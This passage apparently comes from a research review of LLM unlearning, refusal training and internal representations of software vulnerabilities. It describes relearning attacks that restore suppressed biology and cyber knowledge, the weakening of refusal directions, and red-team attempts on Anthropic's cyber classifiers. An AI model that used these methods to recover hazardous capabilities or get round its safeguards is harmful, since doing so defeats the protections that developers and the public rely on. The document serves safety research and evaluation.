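Dang and colleagues suppressed biology and cyber security together, so the training may have taught the model a single response, which is to shift its activity whenever a text resembles the material it was trained to forget. If so, retraining on either subject would weaken that response and make both subjects available again. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the model stores the two subjects in overlapping ways, so that rebuilding one rebuilds the other.

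Several results fit the off-switch explanation better. After retraining on five cyber samples, the model answered about 400 more biology questions correctly, and five texts about computer security could not have taught it that much biology. The same retraining raised its MMLU score from 55.9% to 58.2%, almost exactly its score before unlearning. This looks more like a general reversal of the unlearning than the return of one body of knowledge.

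Dang and colleagues also ran a second, more direct test. They used biology material alone to estimate how unlearning had shifted the model's internal activity, then cancelled that shift. Cyber scores rose to between 40% and 42% in all four versions in the table. A correction based only on biology could hardly have restored cyber knowledge unless the training had suppressed both subjects in much the same way. The test is a diagnostic with little bearing on practical attacks, because it needs a copy of the original model, which already has the knowledge.

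The same test changes how the low scores in the table should be interpreted. The truthfulness, sentiment and refusal versions had recovered almost no cyber knowledge after retraining on five samples, but that knowledge had remained in the models throughout. Their slow relearning indicated that the knowledge was better hidden.

Training on Wikipedia text restored nothing, but this probably isn't evidence against a general switch. Wikipedia was the retain set, so the model had already learned to treat such text normally, and more training on it would correct little. Other unrelated material might have a different effect. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which ordinary training on unrelated tasks accidentally undid unlearning.

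Xiao and colleagues also offer an account of how such a switch could arise. They recorded the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B on forget-set text and found that most of the variation lay along a few broad directions, which many texts share, with the rest spread thinly over a great many minor ones. Unlearning mostly changed the broad directions, and retraining reversed those changes most readily, often by more than 90%. Under a simplified model of training, they derive the share of the change along direction k that retraining reverses:

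share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σₖ² × T)

Here σₖ² is the amount of variation along the direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a positive constant. Suppose, using invented numbers, that c × σₖ² is 0.1 for a broad direction and 0.001 for a minor one. After 30 steps, retraining would reverse about 95% of the change along the broad direction and about 3% along the minor one. Because different forget texts share the broad directions, retraining on a few texts also reverses the change along those directions for the rest.

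None of this rules out some shared knowledge between biology and cyber security. Retraining on biology samples only partly restored cyber security knowledge, which suggests that at least part of the suppression was specific to each subject. The evidence lacks an experiment that suppresses the two subjects separately, in different ways, and then retrains the model on one. If knowledge of the other subject still returned, a shared suppression mechanism would be a much less likely explanation.

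Relearning tests on exploit classes have the same problem. Methods such as RMU push the model's activations the same way for every kind of attack in the forget set. If retraining on buffer overflows also restored knowledge of SQL injection, this would not show that the model links the two, because undoing the shared push could restore both even if the model stored them separately. The cause may matter less to a developer than the risk that, when a single method suppresses many weakness classes at once, restoring one could restore them all.

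### Attempts to make forgetting last

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, hypothesise that ordinary unlearning leaves so much knowledge behind because training first switches off the parts of a model that produce the unwanted behaviour. Once inactive, those parts would no longer affect the output, so further training could not erase them.

The MUDMAN method therefore trains a second copy of the model on the forget set, which should reactivate the inactive parts. It uses this copy to calculate how to change the main model's weights. It then discards each change that would make the main model worse on the retain set, and scales the rest so that the unlearning does not fade as it goes on.

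Sondej and colleagues retrained every model in the same way after unlearning and report that MUDMAN did 40% better than TAR, an earlier method that also trains against simulated relearning. They left out TAR's first stage for the comparison. The largest model had about a billion parameters, and the unlearning targeted biology and the ability to write Python. After the same retraining, a model that had not undergone unlearning scored 43.5% on the WMDP biology questions. MUDMAN kept the score below that while lowering the MMLU score by at most one percentage point.

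Sondej and colleagues did not test cyber security. The Python result at least concerns a skill, but that skill was programming itself, and the retain set was Wikipedia text. The result is some evidence that unlearning can make a coding skill harder to regain, but it does not show that a developer could remove exploit development and keep programming. Sondej and colleagues also left Deeb and Roger's test with separate facts to future work, so MUDMAN may have made the knowledge harder to reach without removing it.

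A second approach moves the wanted behaviour into a new model and leaves the rest behind. It uses distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first used distillation to show how little a model's outputs reveal about what it has kept. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model until its outputs on both languages almost exactly matched those of the English-only model. The bilingual model appeared to have forgotten Korean, but when they trained both models on Korean, it learned the language much faster than the English-only model did.

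A student trained from random weights on the same outputs was about as slow to learn Korean as the English-only model. Hidden knowledge does not appear in a teacher's outputs, so the student cannot copy it. In principle, this avoids the shared-switch problem, because the student inherits neither the switch nor the knowledge it hides.

Lee and colleagues then applied ordinary unlearning to a teacher and distilled the result. Training a new model from nothing is expensive, so their method, UNDO, starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

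student's starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

The number α, from 0 to 1, sets how much of the old model to destroy, and β sets the strength of the noise. A larger α slowed relearning but required more training to repair the damage. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% as much compute and needed labels on only 0.01% of the training data.

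Their arithmetic experiments are the closest thing here to a test on related skills. They tried to remove multiplication and division from a small model while keeping addition and subtraction. Before distillation, the best method left the model with 1.3% accuracy on multiplication and division and 80% on addition and subtraction. RMU did worse on both counts, with 6.8% and 62%. Distillation then slowed the return of multiplication and division. Closely related skills can therefore be separated to a useful degree, at least when they can be defined as neatly as in arithmetic.

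The gains were smaller on a realistic model. With Gemma 2 2B, UNDO slowed relearning on both WMDP-Biology and WMDP-Cyber under seven kinds of retraining, but the MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average. Other methods achieved a similar trade-off between resisting relearning and preserving general performance. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. A large developer could test that explanation more easily.

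### When researchers try more learning rates

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested ten earlier defences by retraining each protected model on hazardous biology at up to five learning rates. Nine of the defences, including RMU and TAR, alter a trained model, and the tenth filters the training data. All ten models reached 60% on the WMDP biology questions at one or more learning rates.

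Testing only one learning rate could have given a very different impression. At the lowest rate, eight of the nine altered models ended below 60% on average, and TAR's score rose only from 29.0% to 30.7% after 510 training steps. At the next rate up, the TAR model passed 60% after about 126 steps. Deeb and Roger found something similar in 2024, when a wide search over training settings recovered knowledge that another of these defences, RepNoise, had suppressed.

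Reaching 60% does not show that the knowledge was hidden in a model all along, however. The unprotected Llama model started at 48.2% and needed retraining to pass 60%, so the retraining must have taught it something, perhaps only how to answer such questions. The filtered model also passed 60%, although its developers had tried to keep the knowledge out from the start. The number of retraining steps each model needed is more informative. At the highest rate, the unprotected model needed about 10, the nine altered models between 20 and 66, and the filtered model about 126. The comparison is rough because the filtered model is not a version of Llama, but the order is what we would expect if the nine defences had hidden more knowledge than they removed.

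Rosati and colleagues propose a defence that makes the model break down when anyone retrains it. At high enough settings, it worked at every learning rate they tried with standard optimisers. But they proved that a knowledgeable attacker can undo any defence of this general kind, though doing so makes the model larger. Their defence also resists retraining on every subject, so it would obstruct a defender who wanted to adapt the model as much as it would obstruct an attacker.

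Their comparison covers biology only and includes neither MUDMAN nor UNDO. It also predates the strongest result on cyber knowledge, which comes from Xiao and colleagues. Following their account of broad and minor directions, they designed a method that concentrates unlearning in the minor ones, and combined it with a 2025 technique from two of MUDMAN's creators. They then ran Deeb and Roger's test on cyber questions, retraining Llama 3.1 8B on some facts and testing it on others:

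| Method | Cyber, unlearned | Cyber, after retraining on other facts | Recovered share | MMLU, unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% | 52.8% |
| Best combination | 25.9% | 31.6% | 18% | 64.7% |

The original model scored 57.6% on the cyber questions and 65.1% on MMLU. RMU therefore did considerable damage to general knowledge, yet most of the cyber knowledge returned after retraining. The combination did almost no damage to general knowledge, and little of the cyber knowledge returned. Each held-out set has fewer than 157 questions, so the combination's rise from 25.9% to 31.6% could be noise, but the 23-point gap between the two methods after retraining is too large to be noise.

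## Does refusal of one kind of request extend to related kinds?

Refusal training, unlike unlearning, aims to change only a model's willingness to use a skill. The developer shows the model suitable refusals to requests it should decline, or rewards it for declining them, until it usually declines requests of that kind.

A model trained to refuse requests for buffer-overflow exploits might also begin to refuse requests for SQL injection, without losing any skill at either. Or it might refuse only the buffer-overflow requests. Neither result would show whether the two skills depend on each other.

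### Lowering refusals on one topic

In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) made two open models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, refuse less on one topic and then measured refusals on six others. They ran the experiment once with cybersecurity as the target and once with "safety", their label for a broad set of dangerous requests. The table gives the percentage of requests each model refused. The last row covers XSTest, prompts they used to check for refusals of harmless requests.

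| Topic | Mistral, original | After targeting cyber | After targeting safety | Qwen, original | After targeting cyber | After targeting safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 93.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 98.0 | 91.0 | 18.3 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 100 | 100 | 71.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 100 | 94.5 | 62.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 35.0 | 24.6 | 7.0 |
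| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 |
| XSTest | 42.0 | 44.5 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 47.0 | 10.5 |

Lowering refusals of cybersecurity requests had a fairly limited effect on other topics. Mistral lost about a third of its safety refusals but changed little on most other topics. Qwen lost only seven points on safety and about ten on sensitive content. When Mushtaq and colleagues used a second method for comparison, safety refusals fell to 75% in Mistral and 83% in Qwen. The effect therefore spread to safety to some extent in both models with both methods.

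Targeting safety had a much wider effect, and cybersecurity refusals fell most. Mistral's cyber refusals fell by 85% of their original level, while the safety refusals that the training targeted fell by 61%. In Qwen the falls were 86% and 81%. The training material may explain part of this, because a language model sorted the public prompts into topics, and any hacking requests it filed under safety would have lowered cyber refusals directly. But mislabelled hacking requests would not explain why Mistral's refusals on bias fell from 96.5% to 39.5%. The researchers also trained Qwen differently in the two experiments, so Mistral gives the cleaner comparison between them.

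General knowledge barely changed. When cybersecurity was the target, Mistral's MMLU score went from 59.7% to 59.4% and Qwen's from 71.7% to 71.5%. This fits the idea that a model's willingness can change a great deal while its ability stays the same, but the researchers recorded only whether the models complied with cyber requests, not whether the answers would have worked.

Mushtaq and colleagues call the spread "emergent misalignment", a term other researchers introduced for models that gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after training on insecure code. The behavior Mushtaq and colleagues report is milder, since a model that stops refusing isn't necessarily malicious. The spread is still a practical problem for anyone who wants a model to help with security work and keep its other refusals.

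They then tried to contain the spread by adding refusals on the other topics to the training data, much as a retain set protects knowledge. They report this only for the safety experiment, and give only the best result from several mixtures. Mistral's refusals on cybersecurity recovered from 10% to 69.5%, slightly above the original model's rate, but its refusals on bias reached only 56.5%. Qwen's recovered to 55% on cybersecurity and 70% on bias. With the comparison method, Mistral recovered fully on bias and refused 99% of cybersecurity requests, far more than the original model. Containment worked unevenly and required examples from every topic to be protected, so the results are little guide to what happens to topics a developer forgets to include.

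Similarity between topics may explain why training on cybersecurity affected safety and little else. Mushtaq and colleagues compared the models' internal activity on the different topics before this training. In Mistral, cybersecurity most resembled safety, and safety resembled all the other topics, which matches the pattern of refusals after training. They trained on only two topics, so the match is suggestive at best. If it holds more generally, refusals about two weakness classes should be closely linked, because requests for a buffer-overflow exploit and an SQL injection exploit presumably resemble each other more than either resembles a question about religion. The experiments treat cybersecurity as one topic, so they can't confirm this.

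### One direction or several?

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controlled refusal. A direction is a fixed pattern across the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Weakening this one made models refuse fewer harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. If all refusals depended on one direction, training that acted on it would affect refusals on every topic, so it would be hard to train a model to refuse only one class of exploit.

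In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B. Some kinds were about safety, such as hate speech and help with crime. In others, the model declined because a question was too vague or needed an ability it lacked. They compared the directions using cosine similarity, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were close to 0. The safety directions were more similar to one another than to the rest.

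Strengthening almost any of the directions made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. In Gemma, strengthening each of the 11 directions made the model refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones, on a test built so that the unaltered model refused half of each. Llama 3 8B and an older Qwen model mostly behaved the same way, though the direction for vague questions had a much weaker effect in both. The models refuse nearly everything at these strengths, which could hide differences between categories, but Joad and colleagues also tried weaker settings, and refusals of harmful and harmless requests still rose together. The wording of the refusals did differ. One direction produced moral objections, another statements that the model isn't human, and a third short expressions of confusion.

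To find out why, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler components called features. They found a small set of features shared by the different kinds of refusal and a larger set specific to one or a few kinds, such as features for legal disclaimers. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also reports features shared across categories of harm, although its results varied by category. The seven categories it analysed did not include computer attacks, so the evidence for shared features is weakest for software exploits.

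Models may also differ in what triggers a refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compares four models. In two of them, refusal appears to depend on a general sense that a request is harmful. In a third, it depends on moral content more broadly, and the fourth fits neither pattern clearly. In the first two, a refusal learned for one weakness class might extend to any other request that looks equally harmful. Those models might also comply with a dangerous request that looks like routine programming. A result from one developer's model may therefore not hold for another's.

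Refusals don't have to be this general, because models distinguish kinds of harm well. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) sorted harmful prompts into ten categories using the same internal activity that produced its refusal score. On average, its classifier had about a 94% chance of ranking a prompt from a given category above one from outside it, compared with 50% for guessing. The model therefore contains the information needed for category-specific refusals, whether or not ordinary refusal training uses it.

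*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes another 2026 study in which researchers trained models to mark each refusal with its category. They could then control refusals in several categories separately. This is the best sign that a developer could adjust refusals about one subject without affecting others, but the categories were broad, and the researchers gained separate control only after training the models for that purpose.

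### Strengthening spreads more easily than weakening

When Joad and colleagues weakened one category's direction, the effect was usually small. In a test covering all the categories, no single direction undid more than about 14% of the refusals in Gemma, while single directions undid 14% to 39% in Llama. In Qwen, most undid under 15%, but one undid 74%. A direction calculated from all 11 categories undid between 70% and 87%, which Joad and colleagues take as evidence of a shared core. But that direction drew on every category it was tested on, so its broad effect is less surprising.

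Their account isn't fully consistent either. Elsewhere they write that weakening the safety direction made refusals collapse across the safety categories but left many of the others intact. Yet by their figures, weakening it undid only 2% to 14% of refusals overall. Both could be true only if safety refusals made up a small part of the test, or if the tests differed in some way. Under either result, weakening the direction left at least some kinds of refusal in place, so the contrast with strengthening it still holds.

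If several internal signals can each trigger a refusal, strengthening one is enough to make the model decline, but weakening one leaves the others in place. Similarly, any one detector can set off a building's fire alarm, and disconnecting one leaves the others working. Joad and colleagues cite work by Prakash and colleagues (2026) that is consistent with this explanation, in which some refusal features stay dormant until others are suppressed.

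Mushtaq and colleagues' safety experiment seems to conflict with this, since weakening refusals there affected almost every category. One possible explanation is that training can lower refusals by changing any part of the model involved in them, and may have damaged a part that the categories share.

The asymmetry would partly help a developer who wants a model to refuse one kind of exploit. The model would probably also refuse requests for related exploits, leaving attackers fewer alternatives, but it would probably refuse defenders who ask about the same flaws too. None of these studies tested this directly by training a model to refuse some kinds of request and then testing it on kinds left out of the training. Strengthening a direction by hand is a cruder change than refusal training, and the models had at most nine billion parameters.

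Large commercial models are far better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports tests of the model without its outside classifiers on 16 areas of the company's usage policy. Opus 5 avoided helping with 96.3% of harmful requests and refused only 0.09% of harmless ones on the same sensitive subjects. Good training can evidently stop refusals from spreading to most harmless requests, although the published averages don't show how cyber security compares with the other areas. Joad and colleagues also mention a 2026 study by Kim and Kim in which training on the reasons for refusing, instead of stock phrases, reduced mistaken refusals without making the model less safe.

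Even so, the trade-off remains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, when tested as an agent, again without the outside safeguards, the model helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but also refused malicious requests least often. This is what we would expect if willingness to help with one kind of security task rises and falls with willingness to help with others, but the models also differ in many other ways that could explain the result.

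### How Claude Opus 5's classifiers divide cyber work

Anthropic uses a monitoring system to block cyber attacks instead of relying on the model's own refusals. A probe checks the internal activity of Claude Opus 5 in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. The system uses both results to determine whether to block the exchange. These safeguards don't remove the model's ability to write exploits. With them off, Opus 5 built full exploits in about half its attempts on one Firefox test, and customers in the company's verification programme can use the model with fewer restrictions.

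In July 2026 Anthropic published the categories behind its cyber classifiers, which were first written for Claude Fable 5, a stronger model than Opus 5. The four categories are prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Dual-use work serves both attackers and defenders. Opus 5 follows the same scheme, with the main exception that it may look for flaws in source code.

| Activity | Opus 5's default | Anthropic's reason |
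|---|---|---|
| Secure coding, fixing known flaws, responding to attacks | Allowed | Little or no chance of abuse |
| Finding flaws in source code | Allowed | A normal part of writing secure software |
| Finding flaws in compiled programs | Blocked | More often an attacker's technique |
| Penetration testing and exploit development | Blocked | Legitimate only with the right person and authorisation |
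| Ransomware, other malware, evading defences | Blocked | Helps attackers far more than defenders |

Source code is the text programmers write, and a compiled program is the version a machine runs. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the compiled program, so the form of the software is a rough guide to whether a defender or an attacker is asking. Anthropic accepts that the block will stop some people who have innocent reasons for examining a compiled program.

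None of these lines separates one weakness class from another. A user can ask Opus 5 to find and fix an out-of-bounds write in a C file, but not to write an exploit for it, and the same applies to an SQL injection flaw in a web application. Anthropic names only one weakness family in its categories, memory corruption, which it gives as an example of exploit development. Blocking exploit development across all classes while still allowing repair is close to what a developer would want from suppression. Anthropic does this by sorting requests, which doesn't require the model's skills to be separable.

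The ban on examining compiled programs probably restricts work on memory-safety flaws more than work on injection flaws, because memory-safety flaws are most common in C and C++ programs, which are often distributed in compiled form. Anthropic's figures don't show whether it does.

### What the published figures cover

Anthropic measured coverage by compiling examples of each harmful category and calculating the share that the classifiers flagged. It reports that Opus 5's classifiers flagged nearly as many examples as Fable 5's and far more than those on earlier models outside the Fable line. The result is a single total for all the categories, so a classifier could score 95% while missing every example of a weakness class that made up 5% of the collection.

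To measure false positives, Anthropic sampled real conversations about security and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones. Opus 5's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's did. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic expects them to intervene about 85% less often overall. Much of that reduction may come from the decision to allow searches of source code, so it doesn't mean 85% fewer mistakes. By default, Anthropic's own apps send blocked requests to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, so some users still get an answer.

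Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic's classifiers block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but too close to dangerous ones. A wider margin catches more attacks but also obstructs more defenders. Anthropic chose a wider margin for Claude Fable 5.1. It also gave Opus 5.5 a temporarily wider margin while it works on false positives, even though that model follows the same policy as Opus 5. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards on its general-release models "block most cyber work". It offers vetted security teams three levels of wider access.

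Some evidence suggests that the safeguards hold across weakness classes. Anthropic's automated attempts to get past Opus 5's safeguards included exploiting Log4Shell, an injection flaw in a Java logging tool, and known flaws in glibc, a C library. Few attempts succeeded, but the company again gives only one overall rate. Outside testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours on a set of example tasks and completed one, in a way that Anthropic doesn't expect to work readily on the others. The safeguards can evidently have a gap that is specific to one task, and an overall rate could hide a similar gap for one weakness class.

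Anthropic treats types of vulnerability as distinct when it grades such failures. Its draft severity scale is based partly on how many targets, tasks or attack types a technique works on, and it gives SQL injection and cross-site scripting as examples of vulnerability types. Publishing the classifiers' coverage for each type would show whether they protect against some types better than others. A stronger test would leave one type out of the classifiers' training examples and then measure how many requests of that type they caught. The probe's result would depend partly on how similarly the model represents different types of vulnerability.

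## Do models represent different kinds of vulnerability in a shared way?

How similarly a model represents different kinds of vulnerability matters for unlearning as well as for Anthropic's probe. If a model represents out-of-bounds writes and SQL injection in much the same way, a change aimed at one will probably affect the other. If it represents them separately, a developer could in principle suppress one without affecting the other.

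In *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of structure in eight open models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters. They gave the models pairs of C programs, showing the code before and after a programmer fixed a vulnerability. The main dataset has 1,618 pairs from real repairs. They used two others, with 423 and 4,101 pairs, to check that the results didn't depend on how one group of researchers had collected the code. The models only read the programs, while the researchers recorded the models' internal activity.

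### Telling weakness classes apart

The researchers used linear probes, which can only multiply a model's activations by fixed weights and add up the results. A more powerful classifier might compute the answer itself, so success with a linear probe is better evidence that the activations already contain the information in an accessible form. They scored the probes by AUROC. For a probe that detects vulnerable programs, this is the chance that it scores a random vulnerable program higher than a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

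Melo and colleagues first trained probes on only the vulnerable programs to distinguish two weakness classes at a time. The median AUROC was 0.877, but the probes did much worse on similar memory flaws, scoring between 0.58 and 0.72. Some of that difficulty comes from the labels, because the classes include out-of-bounds reads, out-of-bounds writes and the broader MITRE class that contains both.

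The high scores may partly reflect what the programs do rather than their vulnerabilities. A program with an SQL injection flaw queries a database, while a program with a buffer overflow copies data in memory, so a probe could separate the two even if the model represented neither flaw. Melo and colleagues accept this and call the result "functional encoding". Running the same probes on the repaired programs would show how much of the separation remains without the flaws.

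What the probes detect may not matter much for suppression, though. Methods such as GUARD-IT and LIRA depend on recognising which inputs belong to the forget set. Injection flaws should be easy for them to distinguish from memory-safety flaws, but similar memory-safety flaws should be hard to distinguish from each other. A developer who used such a method against out-of-bounds writes would therefore probably affect out-of-bounds reads as well, at least in models of this size.

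### A direction that several families share

Melo and colleagues then looked for a difference between vulnerable and repaired code that holds across weakness classes. At each layer, they averaged the model's activity over the vulnerable programs and over the repaired ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

d = (v̄ − s̄) ÷ ‖v̄ − s̄‖

Here v̄ is the average for the vulnerable programs and s̄ the average for the repaired ones. Dividing by the length of the difference, ‖v̄ − s̄‖, leaves a direction of length 1, which they call the vulnerability direction. They tested it on pairs that had played no part in calculating it. The direction ranks pair i correctly if

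(vᵢ − sᵢ) · d > 0

which means that the vulnerable version lies further along d than its repaired counterpart. This was true of 87% to 88% of pairs through most of the network, against 50% by chance. It fell to 70% at the last layer.

To test for transfer, they calculated a separate direction for each of four weakness families: memory safety, injection, resource leaks and information disclosure. A direction from one family ranked pairs from the others correctly 83.9% of the time on average. The memory-safety direction, for example, ranked 80.0% of resource-leak pairs correctly. Transfer involving injection was weaker, at 70% to 75%.

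The average is hard to reconcile with the separate figures, which imply something nearer 80%. With either average, most of the signal transfers across families. If a direction ranks 87.5% of all pairs correctly, an average of 80% to 84% across families retains between 80% and 90% of the above-chance performance. For injection, the share is between about half and two-thirds. The comparison is rough because the transfer figures average over all the layers, including the weak last one, and come from a single model and dataset. But the figures suggest that injection differs more from the other families than those families differ from one another.

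### Why single programs are harder

The same models give a much weaker signal about a program on its own. When Melo and colleagues trained probes to label single programs as vulnerable or repaired, the best AUROC was 0.648, meaning the probe correctly ranked a random vulnerable program against a random repaired one about 65% of the time. When the two were versions of the same program, the direction ranked them correctly 87% to 88% of the time.

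In the models, the flaw shifts a program's position along the direction slightly, and everything else about the program shifts it a lot. Suppose one program scores 10 when repaired and 11 when vulnerable, and another scores 14 and 15. The vulnerable version scores higher in both pairs, but no single cut-off separates the vulnerable programs from the repaired ones. Similarly, weighing a stranger once tells you little about whether they are wearing a heavy coat, because people's weights differ by far more than the couple of kilograms it adds, but weighing the same person with and without the coat makes the difference obvious.

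A small neural network did no better than the linear probes on single programs, scoring between 0.635 and 0.644, though a larger one might do better. Giving the model something to compare the program with may also help. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe for each of nine weakness classes. On a 7-billion-parameter coding model, the probes were right 68% of the time when the model saw only the code, and 79% when it first saw a few labelled examples.

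Because safe and vulnerable programs overlap along the vulnerability direction, a safeguard that blocked everything beyond some point on it would block many safe programs and miss many vulnerable ones. The direction is better suited to code review, where the code before and after each proposed change can be compared.

### Vulnerability, or the look of a repair?

The vulnerable version in these pairs is always the older one, so the direction may partly track what code changes look like in general, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. Programmers repair many kinds of flaw by adding a check or swapping one function for another. If memory-safety repairs resembled repairs of information leaks, a direction learned from one would rank pairs from the other correctly even if the model represented no danger common to both. That would also explain why injection repairs, which often deal with special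 characters instead of sizes, transfer less well.

The natural control is a set of harmless edits, such as refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. If the direction also ranked those before-and-after pairs consistently, it would be tracking edits. Melo and colleagues didn't run this test because suitable data are scarce. The one C++ refactoring dataset they cite has 16 examples.

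The vulnerable versions were 20% longer on average. This counts against the idea that the direction simply detects added checks, since those usually make the repaired version longer, but the direction could be tracking length itself. After the researchers removed the part of the activity that length could predict, the probes' best scores on single programs stayed between 0.64 and 0.66. This suggests that the probes don't rely only on length, but the check doesn't cover ranking pairs, where a length cue would help most.

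A direction for secure code might also reflect bug-fixing in general. In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) calculated one direction for secure code and another for working code, the second using programs with ordinary bugs added. The two directions were almost unrelated in two general-purpose Llama models, with cosine similarities of 0.02 and 0.09, but more similar in three coding models, at 0.19, 0.30 and 0.44. So all five models represent security as more than bug-fixing, but the coding models seem to link the two. Suppressing one in a coding model might therefore damage the other. Wendlinger and colleagues recorded the model's activity as it chose between a secure and an insecure answer, so their direction may differ from the one that Melo and colleagues found.

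The type of fix a vulnerability needs seems to affect how well probes perform. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports an average AUROC of about 0.70 for probes that predict whether code both works and is secure. The probes did better on nine weakness classes in which untrusted input reaches something sensitive, such as a database query, and the usual fix inserts a named check or conversion. They did worse on nine in which the fix changes a setting to a safer value, such as a longer key. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009). The paper groups SQL injection with path traversal, where a user-supplied file name gives access to files it shouldn't, but this grouping reflects how the flaws are fixed at least as much as the flaws themselves.

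### Readable signals that do little

Even a direction that did track vulnerability might have no effect on what a model does. In *The Format-Reliability Gap*, Sandoval (2026) describes models that write an SQL injection flaw into a program and then name and fix the flaw when asked, so they have the information but don't use it while writing.

Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, measured the gap between the information probes can read from a model and the information the model uses. They studied five weakness classes in Python code written by Llama 3.1 8B. The model has 1,024 attention heads, small components that control how information from earlier text feeds into the current word. For each class, they trained a probe on every head and selected the 256 heads whose probes scored best. They then switched these heads off one at a time and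 measured how much the model's preference for safe code over vulnerable code changed.

A head's probe score was almost uncorrelated with its influence (at most 0.072 in either direction), and the most influential head ranked between 64th and 249th by probe score. Anyone who used probes to choose which parts of a model to suppress could easily choose the wrong ones.

The signals for different classes were also in different parts of the model. The best layer for probing was between the 9th and the 11th for four of the classes, but it was the last layer for programs that fail to check a server's certificate. Probes on 960 heads were at least 65% accurate for that class, while no head reached that accuracy for path traversal.

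Yan and Yao then tried activation steering, which adds a direction to a model's activity as it writes. They calculated a separate direction for each class and added it at the most influential heads. The table shows the share of programs with the target flaw, the share that worked, and the most common kind of repair in the pairs used to calculate each direction.

| Weakness class | Most common repair | Vulnerable, before | Vulnerable, after | Working, before | Working, after |
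|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe deserialisation | Safer function (71%) | 64.7% | 19.6% | 58.8% | 54.9% |
| Cross-site scripting | Added check (44%) | 54.9% | 17.6% | 90.2% | 78.4% |
| Code injection | Safer function (58%) | 51.0% | 33.3% | 25.5% | 9.8% |
| Path traversal | No clear type (64%) | 32.9% | 27.1% | 72.9% | 54.3% |
| Certificate checking | No clear type (58%) | 5.9% | 7.8% | 41.2% | 60.8% |

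Steering worked best on unsafe deserialisation, which means rebuilding objects from untrusted data in a way that can run an attacker's code, and on cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker plant a script in a web page. It did little for the two classes whose repairs followed no clear pattern, although the certificate flaw was rare even without steering. With only five classes and 51 to 70 test tasks in each, these results are only suggestive. But they fit the suspicion that these directions capture a habit of repair, such as replacing one function with a safer one, as much as any general idea of danger.

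In four of the five classes, steering towards security also left fewer working programs. Adding a second direction for correctness, at heads chosen for their influence on it, recovered some or all of that loss in all four. For unsafe deserialisation, using both directions eliminated the flaw in the test programs and raised the share of programs that worked to 94.1%. These are best-case results because Yan and Yao chose the settings on the same tasks they used to measure them. Settings chosen on separate data still did better than no steering in four of the five classes.

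They never tested the direction for one class on another class. Their results show that weakness classes respond differently to steering, which could be true whether or not the classes share a cause.

### One push for many classes

An experiment by Yu and colleagues weighs against a strong shared cause. Their method adds the correction for a weakness class only when that class's probe detects a risk. On the 7-billion-parameter coding model, this raised the share of secure programs from 76.8% to as much as 85.7%. They also tried to make the code less secure by reversing the corrections for all nine classes and adding them together. This hardly worked, as between 75.5% and 80.4% of the programs were still secure, depending on how they had calculated the corrections.

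If the nine corrections had a large part in common, adding them together should have reinforced that part. Yu and colleagues guess that the corrections partly cancelled out instead. However, a correction can be mostly specific to its class and still contain a smaller shared part, which a crude sum would hide.

Wendlinger and colleagues, by contrast, used a single direction for all weakness classes. They calculated it from 50 pairs of Python programs with a mixture of flaws and tested it on 91 programming tasks in Python, C and C++ that cover 34 weakness classes. The share of programs that both worked and were secure rose in all six models, by between 0.9 and 7.5 percentage points. Reversing the direction lowered the share in four models and raised it slightly in the other two. One direction can evidently help across a varied set of tasks, but an average over 34 classes could hide large gains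 in a few and none in the rest.

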